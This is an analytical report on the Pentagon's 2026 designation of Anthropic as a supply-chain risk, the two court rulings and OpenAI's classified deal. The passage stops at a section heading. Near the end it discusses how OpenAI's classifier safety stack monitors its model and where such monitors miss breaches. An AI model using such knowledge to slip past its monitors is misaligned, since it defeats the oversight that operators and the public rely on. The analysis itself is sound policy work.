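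In February, before the ban, a Pentagon source said of Claude, "It will be an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle." Claude was then reportedly the only frontier model on the department's classified systems, and both the military and its large suppliers had built it into their own software. Developers of such software write instructions for a particular model and check its answers, and they have to redo much of that work when they replace the model. Anthropic's cooperation made the move easier. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) offered to supply the models at nominal cost during the transition, with help from the company's engineers.

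Michael told reporters that it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model", regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. The leading lab may change from month to month, he argued, so a military tied to one supplier could end up with an inferior model. This concern describes the military's dependence better than the fear of sabotage does. Anthropic couldn't have switched Claude off, and the copies already on military networks could technically have kept running without the company. But those copies would never have improved, and only Anthropic could train their successors.

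The Pentagon's replacements include OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael claimed that military users of Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either, though he had an interest in presenting the change as an improvement. A US official who spoke anonymously paid for Claude at home and said it did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil's restrictions rather than the quality of its models.

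Having several suppliers protects the Pentagon if one falls behind, fails or leaves. It also weakens any limit a single supplier tries to impose, because the Pentagon can give the work to a competitor with looser terms. Hegseth made this argument to Amodei on 24 February, telling him that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised Anthropic's concerns or would ever have a veto. Those vendors were not yet in place for classified work, but by September, according to Michael, they were doing most of it.

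## The supply-chain risk designation of Anthropic and the court cases

The dispute over Anthropic's usage policy began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to expand its business with the company by offering Claude on GenAI.mil. It told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses" by the department and its contractors. Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. By March 2026, the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk and Anthropic had sued in two courts, which later reached opposite results.

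### Three months of negotiation

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reconstructed the talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon from emails and sworn statements, most of which neither side disputed. Dario Amodei and the Pentagon's Emil Michael corresponded from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026 and exchanged draft contract language. Amodei based his case mainly on what Claude could and couldn't do. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also thought that AI had made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers if it couldn't accept Anthropic's limits on these uses.

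Anthropic also gave a non-technical reason, saying that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had started the company. That objection would have remained even if a more reliable model had resolved Amodei's worry about weapons.

Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December explains some of the Pentagon's irritation. He said Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. Lin read this as an offer to be flexible, but an officer could easily hear it as a requirement to phone a software company for permission in the middle of an operation. In his later risk memo, Michael wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain", but Lin found no evidence that the company had asked for anything beyond its usage policy.

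The disagreement became public in January 2026. On January 9, Hegseth ordered the department to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. He also said in remarks about Anthropic that he would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Amodei published a long essay that month calling for firm limits on what democracies do with AI, and discussed the subject with the New York Times in February. An Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in an overseas operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit press reports that identified the operation as the capture of Nicolás Maduro.

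Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

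### Two posts, then the paperwork

President Trump posted his order to all federal agencies at 3:47 p.m. the next day. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company. Read literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military, such as answering customers' emails.

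The formal documents came after the posts. Michael's four-page risk memo is dated 2 March, one business day later. Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. The same morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic filed both lawsuits on 9 March. Around that time, more than a hundred business customers asked what the ban meant for them. The company estimated that the measures, if they remained in force, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. Anthropic produced these estimates for a lawsuit, and nobody could test them because Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March suspending the measures challenged in her court.

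### What the two statutes allow

Hegseth relied on two laws, according to a guide for contractors by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). One of them, section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from procurements for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command of forces or weapons. Congress passed it after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB stick to get into classified Pentagon networks, according to Lawfare, a legal publication. The section defines supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" could sabotage a national security system, plant harmful functions in it or otherwise subvert it, in order to spy on it or impair it.

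Before using section 3252, the secretary must consult procurement officials and determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they wouldn't work. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The power covers national security systems and certain equipment bought for them. It does not extend to other agencies, or to contractors whose work is unrelated to those systems.

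The other law, section 4713 of title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It defines the risk more broadly, as the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" an information technology product, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. Hegseth again had to find that removal was necessary and that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. He also found an "urgent national security interest" that required immediate action. The order to remove Claude from the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' work was based on this law.

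Anthropic filed two lawsuits because, as Lawfare pointed out, a company challenging an exclusion under section 4713 must petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the notice. Anthropic brought its other claims in California. Neither law supports the total commercial boycott that Hegseth announced on X, and the government conceded in the California case that he had no statutory basis for it.

### Judge Lin's ruling

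On 27 August Lin gave summary judgment, a decision without trial, for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that Congress had aimed section 3252 at covert acts and hacks, which are quite different from a company openly insisting on contract terms. The government argued that Anthropic's public hostility, together with the executive's question about an operation, showed that the company might turn to sabotage if it didn't get its way. Lin found nothing to support that inference. By then the government had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. Lin reasoned that the limits Congress put on the secretary's power would mean nothing if difficult negotiators counted as potential adversaries.

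She also found that the Pentagon had skipped the safeguards in the statute. Hegseth asserted that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record discussed any. He sent identical notices to congressional committees without the legally required explanation, so the legislators meant to check the decision could not tell whether the Pentagon had considered simply changing suppliers. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, instead of the under secretary for intelligence.

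Lin thought the stated reasons looked like a pretext because the government's conduct did not fit a sincere fear of sabotage. The Pentagon had worked with Anthropic for two years without raising a supply-chain concern, then produced its justification within days of Hegseth's order. Three days before that order, Hegseth had spoken of compelling the company to supply Claude because it was essential to national security. In April, senior White House officials were discussing with Amodei how the government might work with Anthropic on Mythos.

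Lin's most far-reaching holding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. She cited the officials' own statements. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown as Anthropic engaged in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the clause without speaking publicly. Lin answered that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place throughout the earlier relationship, and that no one at the Pentagon had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

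That answer is good but incomplete. The restrictions mattered more after Hegseth made "any lawful use" the department's policy in January, and staying silent would not have met his ultimatum, which required Anthropic to sign. Lin found that accepting the clause would not have spared Anthropic the designation, because the government had told her it feared hidden changes to the model whatever the contract said. But on 24 February Hegseth had offered to let the company avoid the designation by accepting the clause. The memo is better evidence for her conclusion, because Michael listed the company's public statements among his reasons.

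The government also asked for the extra latitude that courts give it as an employer or customer. In cases following *Pickering*, a 1968 Supreme Court decision about a public employee's speech, judges weigh the speaker's rights against the government's interest in running its operations. Lin held that a government-wide ban, combined with a boycott by private firms, went far beyond managing a contract. She added that the government would lose even under this more lenient test.

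On due process, Lin ruled that the government must normally warn a domestic company and hear its reply before labelling it a security risk. The Pentagon had wrongly assumed that Anthropic could access a deployed model, a mistake the company could have corrected in a reply. Lin relied on a D.C. Circuit decision issued nine days earlier in favour of Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company without first giving it notice and a chance to respond.

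Anthropic lost on some points. Lin rejected its claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers. She also ruled for some agencies that had taken no part in the ban or, on one claim, had taken only interim steps. She said the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

A three-judge panel refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while the case went on, in the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of 8 April. The judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict" (quoted by Krumins and Ligon). Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness", Fox News reported, though the judges had not yet decided whether the exclusion was lawful.

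At the hearing on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, returned to the unpredictability of AI models. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description fits every large language model, so it could not by itself explain why the Pentagon had singled out Anthropic. In the 25 September decision, which Katsas wrote and Rao joined, the majority therefore examined what Anthropic deliberately does to Claude.

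The case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word requires bad intent because it appears alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously". Katsas disagreed because, in his view, Anthropic already manipulates how the product works by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. That made manipulation a "certainty" rather than merely a risk, RedState reported. He had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". But he wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). He concluded that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered necessary and permitted by contract. The majority also rejected the company's free speech and due process claims.

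Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush nominee, dissented. She argued that the Pentagon could not use this law to blacklist a company for "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The majority's reading makes some practical sense, because if a model refuses requests during an attack, the people relying on it are in the same danger whether the supplier acted from malice or principle. But the Pentagon can plan around an open limit much more easily than a hidden one. It can read the contract, test the model and buy another product for the restricted tasks, but these steps don't help much against a saboteur. Henderson's distinction between honest and covert restrictions therefore concerns security as well as fairness.

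Katsas's definition also applies to companies other than Anthropic, because every major American lab trains its commercial models to refuse some requests. If training in a refusal counts as manipulation, all these companies may present a supply-chain risk under section 4713. The majority also cited Anthropic's unresolved contract dispute, which distinguishes it from the other labs for now. The other labs' protection would depend mostly on whether the secretary thinks excluding them is necessary.

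### Why the courts differed

Much of the difference between the courts comes from the wording of the two laws, so both could be right on this point. The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, because that section concerns an adversary, while section 4713 applies to anyone.

Both courts considered whether the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. The wording can't explain why they disagreed on these constitutional questions, but they were reviewing different actions. Lin's case included Trump's order and Hegseth's boycott, and it is hard to see how banning Claude at the housing finance agency protects a weapons system. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Pentagon's exclusion under section 4713, for which a military reason is easier to believe.

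The judges also differed in how much they trusted the government's explanation. Just Security describes two Supreme Court precedents that support opposite approaches. In *Trump v. Hawaii*, which upheld a ban on travel from several countries, the court deferred heavily to the president on national security. In *Department of Commerce v. New York*, it rejected the official reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because that reason seemed contrived. Lin relied on the census case, while Katsas treated balancing the risks of a new technology as the secretary's responsibility.

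The two rulings are hardest to reconcile on urgency. Lin found no emergency that could excuse the failure to hear Anthropic first, whereas the D.C. Circuit upheld an exclusion that Hegseth had justified as urgent. Anthropic had pointed out that the Pentagon required it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. A department that expected sabotage would be unlikely to have left the model running on its classified systems for that long unless it had no substitute, and even then the delay would mean that commanders judged the danger tolerable.

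Together, the rulings left the Pentagon free to remove Claude and keep it out of contractors' work for the department. No ban remained across the rest of the government, and Hegseth's boycott of the company's other business was unlawful. The government thus kept the measure closest to an ordinary purchasing decision.

In October, Anthropic petitioned the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government filed its opposition on 18 November, and the court had not decided as of 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the petition because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are too few to support a confident forecast, but the other judges could adopt the argument in Henderson's dissent.

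### Should a supplier be able to refuse a lawful use?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and said that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would decide the fate of the armed forces. There is a serious argument for this position. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can dismiss Amodei. People will disagree about what counts as mass surveillance or autonomous warfare, and a supplier that enforces limits on them has to interpret those limits, probably without knowing the classified facts. Another company could use the same power for worse reasons, such as its owner's politics or its foreign sales. The military would not let a missile manufacturer approve its targets, and on this view the same rule should apply to the supplier of a model that helps to plan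 an attack.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, stresses the concern about reliability. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow there, had filed a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) agreed with Lin that an appeal to national security must not end judicial review. He wrote that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical system "reserves control over lawful military uses".

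The government is free to stop buying from Anthropic, just as Anthropic is free to refuse its business, and a former supplier has no veto over what the government does. As Lawfare put it, the government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor", and Amodei had offered to help with the move to another supplier. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, also remarked that the Pentagon had invoked a rarely used statute instead of using ordinary procurement channels.

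Letting the contract lapse would not have removed Claude from products that other contractors sold to the Pentagon, and the government told Lin that its usual powers did not deal adequately with Anthropic as a subcontractor. This is the government's best reason for having gone further. But Michael did not mention it in his memo, and Lin noted that procurement rules already offer ways to handle risky subcontractors. The Pentagon could presumably also have required in its contracts that Claude not be used for particular work. A designation is quicker and applies to everyone at once, but these advantages do not depend on calling the supplier a threat.

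The designation also did not get the Pentagon the version of Claude it had asked for, one without the two limits. Only the Defense Production Act might have done that. Hegseth could not easily have used it while maintaining that Anthropic might poison its own model, because he would have been forcing a suspected saboteur to supply the armed forces. His argument about democratic control is a good reason to leave a supplier whose terms he couldn't accept, but it doesn't show why he had to do more than that.

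Anthropic and its supporters argue that the other safeguards are weak. The law has gaps, such as letting agencies buy Americans' personal data without a warrant, and secrecy makes it unlikely that a court will hear of a misuse. A limit the supplier writes into the contract may be the only one that anyone outside the government helped set. The supplier also knows the model's weaknesses better than the customer does. And Anthropic sought only to keep Claude from being used for surveillance or autonomous weapons, so elected officials could still pursue either with another product.

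On 22 April, supporters filed fifteen briefs for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, while Thayer's was the only one listed for the government. Anthropic's supporters included groups of former national security officials and former service secretaries, 149 former judges, and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google. Such briefs show who is worried about a case, but they don't establish which side is right. Several supporters also had interests that overlapped with Anthropic's. TechNet (2026) and other trade associations, for example, represented companies that could face the same treatment and complained of heavy compliance costs.

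Non-renewal would almost certainly also have ended the check that Anthropic says the Pentagon destroyed. The department would have given the work to a supplier with looser terms, and the two limits would have disappeared along with Claude. They were a weak check anyway, since Anthropic had no means of enforcing them. The loss of that check is an objection to demanding "all lawful uses" from every supplier, and it would apply just as much if the Pentagon had simply not renewed Anthropic's contract.

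Deterrence, by contrast, depends on the size of the penalty. If the Pentagon had let the agreement expire, Anthropic would have lost a contract worth at most $200 million and some related business through partners. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars. A lab might accept losing one customer over its principles, but few boards would risk their other customers as well. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin that the government's actions would chill professional debate about the dangers of the technology, and she thought the government could only have made a public example of Anthropic for other companies to see.

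Lin's ruling removes much of that threat by striking down the boycott and the government-wide ban. The D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves a smaller threat to all of a company's defence business, including sales through contractors. It also gives labs little reason to be candid, because under Katsas's reading of section 4713 it did not help Anthropic that it had published its limits, argued for them openly and written them into its contracts.

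## OpenAI's agreement for classified networks

OpenAI had a deal for classified work within hours of Hegseth's announcement that he would designate Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on X on 27 February 2026 that the company would put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026) reports that he named two principles that the Pentagon had accepted and that OpenAI had written into the agreement: a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force, including by autonomous weapons.

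These sounded much like the limits over which Anthropic had just lost its government business. In *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, Laperruque (2026) asked why the Pentagon would accept from one company what it had rejected from another. The wording suggests it did so because most of OpenAI's limits apply only where a law or policy already applies, whereas Anthropic wanted to rule out two uses even where they were legal.

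Only part of the agreement's wording is public. OpenAI published extracts on 28 February and two more sentences on 2 March. In September, the records lawsuit over the prototype contracts led to the release of a version dated 27 February, with long passages blacked out.

### Three red lines and a general permission

OpenAI says it has three "red lines" for its work with the Pentagon, which prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens. The extracts from the contract, however, begin by allowing the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established protocols for safety and oversight.

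The limits that follow are narrower than the red lines. The model may not take over a high-stakes decision if law, regulation or department policy requires a human to approve it. If no such rule exists, the published text doesn't prohibit automating the decision. Similarly, the clause on domestic law enforcement prohibits such work except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the military as a police force, and by other applicable law.

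Repeating a legal prohibition in a contract gives OpenAI its own grounds to object if the Pentagon breaks the law, but it doesn't prohibit anything that was previously legal. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, Alan Rozenshtein, a former lawyer in the Justice Department's National Security Division, gave two possible explanations for the difference between the announcement and the text. OpenAI might know the red lines were "fake" and want them for public relations, or it might understand the contract differently from the Pentagon. The second would be dangerous, since the parties might discover their disagreement only during an operation.

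### A weapon that chooses its own targets

The weapons clause bars the Pentagon from letting the model "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so what it prohibits depends on those rules.

Congress has regulated the use of armed force in general, but *All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports no known statute specifically on autonomous weapons. The post drew on advice from an expert in national security law. The specific rules are in Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Pentagon last revised the directive in January 2023.

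The Federation of American Scientists quoted the original definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Under this definition, a drone that searches an area and attacks whatever matches a description is autonomous, but a missile that an officer aims at a chosen ship is not.

The directive requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" by the people who command and operate the weapon, but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. According to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), those who authorise or operate the weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote in a letter to Hegseth that the procedures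 are also meant to ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within a geographic area, can be stopped and resist enemy manipulation (Gallego, 2026). Senior officials oversee development, testing and fielding.

These engineering and review requirements are substantial, but they do not ban any type of weapon, as a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense when the 2023 revision came out. The US government has also called "appropriate" a "flexible term" whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and functions within one weapon.

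Suppose a commander sends twenty drones to spend an hour searching a ten-kilometre square for air-defence vehicles. An OpenAI model in a data centre processes the drones' sensor reports, picks the vehicles to attack and assigns a drone to each. Nobody approves the individual strikes, so the drones and the model together form an autonomous weapon system.

The commander has still chosen the area, the time and the kind of target. The Pentagon could decide that this is an appropriate level of human judgment for an attack on military vehicles far from any town. If so, no policy would require human control of each strike, and the clause wouldn't prohibit the model from directing the strikes, though the system would still have to pass the required tests and reviews. If the Pentagon's reviewers instead approved the drones only on condition that an operator confirms every target, the clause would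 prohibit the model from taking over that step.

The word "independently" leaves more room for interpretation. If an operator watches the drones on a screen and can call them back, the Pentagon might argue that the model isn't directing them independently. A model that only recommends targets falls outside the clause, even if an officer approves each recommendation within seconds. Laperruque warns about such systems, in which a human is in the loop "in name only". A weapon's category can also change without any change to the weapon itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that some weapons that can already operate fully autonomously are fielded as semi-autonomous purely because of doctrine and policy.

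The clause sets a flexible standard, so it doesn't put OpenAI's red line into the contract. There are good reasons not to prohibit every autonomous weapon. Astral Codex Ten strongly criticises OpenAI's contract but accepts some missile defences on navy ships as clearly appropriate, presumably because a person may be too slow to stop an incoming missile. A flexible standard can distinguish such a defence from a drone hunting people in a city, but OpenAI's red line, as the company states it, has no exception for either.

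### Location data bought from brokers

Many phone apps record where their users go, and data brokers sell the records. In 2021 the New York Times reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had followed Americans' movements without a warrant by buying access to their GPS coordinates. The Pentagon told Senator Ron Wyden that the agency's lawyers had approved the practice. U.S. Special Operations Command bought bulk location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. Laperruque calculated that if only one per cent of those users were American, the military had information on nearly a million Americans.

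OpenAI's February text required any handling of "private information" for intelligence to comply with authorities including the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches; the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA); and Executive Order 12333, under which agencies gather much of their intelligence. The text also prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities".

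A military unit that wanted to use a model to analyse purchased location records could have argued that they were not private information, since anyone could buy them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) concluded that the agreement's wording left location data, web browsing records and financial information from brokers "up for grabs". Even if the records were private, the unit would have needed only some constraint on the monitoring and a defined foreign intelligence purpose.

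The law might not have stopped the unit either. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that electronic location tracking required a warrant. But according to Laperruque, the executive branch has never published its reasons for treating purchased data differently, and no independent court has ruled on the practice. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's national security chief, told a critic on X that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to obtain or analyse commercially available data at scale. The Intercept pointed out that a declassified intelligence report from 2022 describes such collection, including by the Pentagon. Wyden said the department had bought and analysed large amounts of Americans' data for years. If OpenAI shared Mulligan's view when it signed, it relied on a legal protection that the Pentagon didn't recognise.

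After several days of criticism, Altman approached Emil Michael to rework the contract. Altman told employees that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday" and that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The revised language of 2 March prohibits anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon also states that it understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including by buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

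The additions clearly protect an American whom an analyst singles out. For example, asking the model to reconstruct a named journalist's movements from purchased records is deliberate tracking. The February text might have allowed this if the purpose was foreign intelligence.

They help much less when Americans are in the data but aren't the stated target. For example, a unit might buy location records to find people who visit a militia's base abroad, and use the model to map the movements of everyone in the records, including thousands of American travellers. The government calls such collection "incidental" because the target is someone else, though the agency may fully expect to get the Americans' data. On this view, it has not "intentionally" used the model for domestic surveillance. A former Pentagon official who worked on military AI told The Intercept that the word was "the get out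 of jail free card right there".

The hardest case comes when an analyst later searches the same records for phones that were at a protest in Chicago, now intending to find people in the United States. The government has long maintained that surveillance happens when it collects data, not when it searches data it already holds, and has defended searches for Americans' communications under FISA on this basis. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would call it surveillance to build dossiers on private citizens from federal and commercial databases. Carson co-founded Public First, a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

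OpenAI has a good answer to this, because the additions cover the "use" of purchased data as well as its procurement. The word "use" would add little if searches of stored data didn't count, so the better reading is that the Chicago search breaches the contract. However, OpenAI has not published a definition of "tracking" or "monitoring", and the Pentagon's lawyers would interpret the clause first, probably in secret.

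The status of the additions is also less certain than that of the original text. Axios reported on 3 March that nobody had formally signed them. OpenAI presents them as part of its agreement, but the version The Intercept obtained predates them, so it doesn't show whether they took effect.

### The exclusion of intelligence agencies

The exclusion of the Pentagon's intelligence agencies also dates from 2 March, when OpenAI announced that the department had "affirmed" it. The exclusion matters because those agencies include the NSA, which ran several of the programmes that gathered Americans' data in bulk, including a decade of nationwide telephone records.

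OpenAI reported this affirmation in its own words and didn't include it in the contract language it quoted. Rozenshtein said that a restriction of this kind would normally be in the contract, not in a social media post. Carson didn't believe the contract contained one, because it would keep the model from agencies that analyse intelligence for the war against Iran. This is only an inference from what the military would want. Mulligan said she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place", so the company doesn't seem to regard the exclusion as permanent.

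Even a binding exclusion would be hard to apply. Laperruque asks what happens in a joint task force that includes NSA staff, and whether an excluded agency could ask another part of the Pentagon to run a search for it. Poulson noted that OpenAI's separate training contract with U.S. Cyber Command was active when the company announced the exclusion. Cyber Command is not an intelligence agency, but Paul Nakasone, who now sits on OpenAI's board, once led it and the NSA at the same time. Special Operations Command, which bought the prayer-app data, isn't an intelligence agency either, so a rule against the NSA would not keep OpenAI's model away from that dataset.

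### Whether the contract fixes today's rules in place

In response to concerns that the Pentagon may rewrite its own policies, OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today". OpenAI's head of national security partnerships said the company had intended "all lawful use" to mean the law at the time of signing.

The published text only partly supports this. It identifies a dated version of only one policy, Directive 3000.09 of 25 January 2023, in the sentence that requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems to undergo rigorous verification and testing. The sentence about human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" and the general permission refers to "applicable law", both without a date. The years attached to the National Security Act and FISA are parts of their names and don't exclude later amendments.

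Astral Codex Ten consulted a legal expert who was very sceptical that the permitted uses would stay the same if the law changed. Its contributors, who are not lawyers, also thought that the later clauses would not automatically override the general permission. An unpublished clause could settle the matter in OpenAI's favour, but the company hasn't quoted one.

The update of Directive 3000.09 that President Trump ordered in June, with annual reviews to follow, is a test of this promise. Gallego warned that hasty changes could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). He also asked how the new version would handle AI targeting recommendations, which OpenAI's clause doesn't cover. The revision was due by early September, but the press had not reported a new version by early December.

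If the new directive relaxes the testing rules, OpenAI can cite the date in its contract to insist on the 2023 standard. The company's position is much weaker if the directive allows more attacks without human control, because the contract's sentence on that subject has no date. A statute would be harder for the Pentagon to change. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026. The full Senate had not taken up the committee's defence bill by 17 November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

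### Cloud hosting, classifiers and cleared staff

OpenAI argues that its red lines are more enforceable than Anthropic's because, in addition to the contract, it hosts the model only in the cloud, runs its own safety stack and keeps security-cleared employees "in the loop". Claude's history makes this a reasonable argument to raise, since Anthropic had a stricter policy but couldn't see whether the Pentagon followed it. The drones and the location records show how much OpenAI's three measures could add.

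Cloud hosting keeps the model where OpenAI can run other controls, but detects nothing by itself. OpenAI's claim that it also rules out fully autonomous weapons is doubtful. Astral Codex Ten objected that a model in the cloud can steer a weapon remotely, as a human pilot steers a drone. The twenty drones in the example work this way. They would depend on a data link that an enemy might jam, which gives the military a practical reason to prefer another design, but cloud hosting does not prohibit this one. Nor does it hinder the analysis of location records.

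The safety stack could do more. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* explains that the stack's classifiers are small models that monitor the large one. A classifier might well recognise that the model is assigning targets or reconstructing people's movements. It would have more trouble telling whether this breaches the contract, because the contract's limits depend on human control and intention, and the classifier would often lack the facts to judge either. For example, an officer may approve the targets in a separate system that the classifier can't see. Location records may consist of device numbers and coordinates, without the owners' nationality or the reason for the search.

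OpenAI could avoid this problem with a classifier that blocks a whole category of requests, such as any attempt to trace individuals through bulk location data. The block would work regardless of the analyst's intent, but it would also stop lawful searches for foreign targets. Astral Codex Ten considered this the only one of OpenAI's methods that might work, provided that the company is allowed to block lawful uses, as OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak had suggested it is. The blog found it strange that OpenAI hadn't stressed this point or published the clause. OpenAI says it retains "full discretion" over the safety stack, but that phrase comes from its commentary on the agreement, not from the contract language it quoted. The Pentagon, which had just rejected a supplier's "veto", would also have to accept OpenAI's software blocking some lawful uses.

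Under the February amendment, OpenAI embeds engineers who help government staff set up and use the system. The Pentagon can send them to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, The Intercept found. An engineer working beside analysts could learn things a classifier can't detect, such as where a dataset came from and why someone wants it searched. These engineers are probably OpenAI's best chance of noticing a breach, but their job in the published wording is to help users, not to audit them. They also serve a department with more than two million service members and almost 800,000 civilian staff. OpenAI also promises to involve safety researchers, but doesn't explain whether they review requests beforehand, examine records afterwards or only advise. The legal expert consulted for Astral Codex Ten doubted that the Pentagon would give any of these people a meaningful role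 in sensitive work.

An engineer who did learn of the Chicago search could tell a military supervisor, but complaints within the department ultimately go to Hegseth, who according to CNBC has the final say over how the Pentagon uses the contract. Altman told his employees this at a meeting in early March. The former Pentagon AI official doubted that even a one-star general could escalate such a problem without the defence secretary "moving them around". The engineer could also tell OpenAI colleagues who have the necessary clearance and access, but the company would then have to take the complaint back to the Pentagon.

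Neither route leads to an independent overseer, and nothing in the published text provides for OpenAI to inform a court, an inspector general or Congress. The Pentagon planned a working group on AI capabilities, privacy and security with the leading labs and cloud companies, but that group too would consist of the Pentagon and its suppliers.

The missing procedure may be in the February amendment's "System Oversight" section, which the government blacked out completely. The heading could refer to monitoring by OpenAI, supervision by the Pentagon or some arrangement between them. The Intercept found no such section in the papers it received on Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for those companies' agreements on classified networks. The comparison therefore doesn't show that OpenAI negotiated more oversight than Google or xAI did.

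### What ending the contract would achieve

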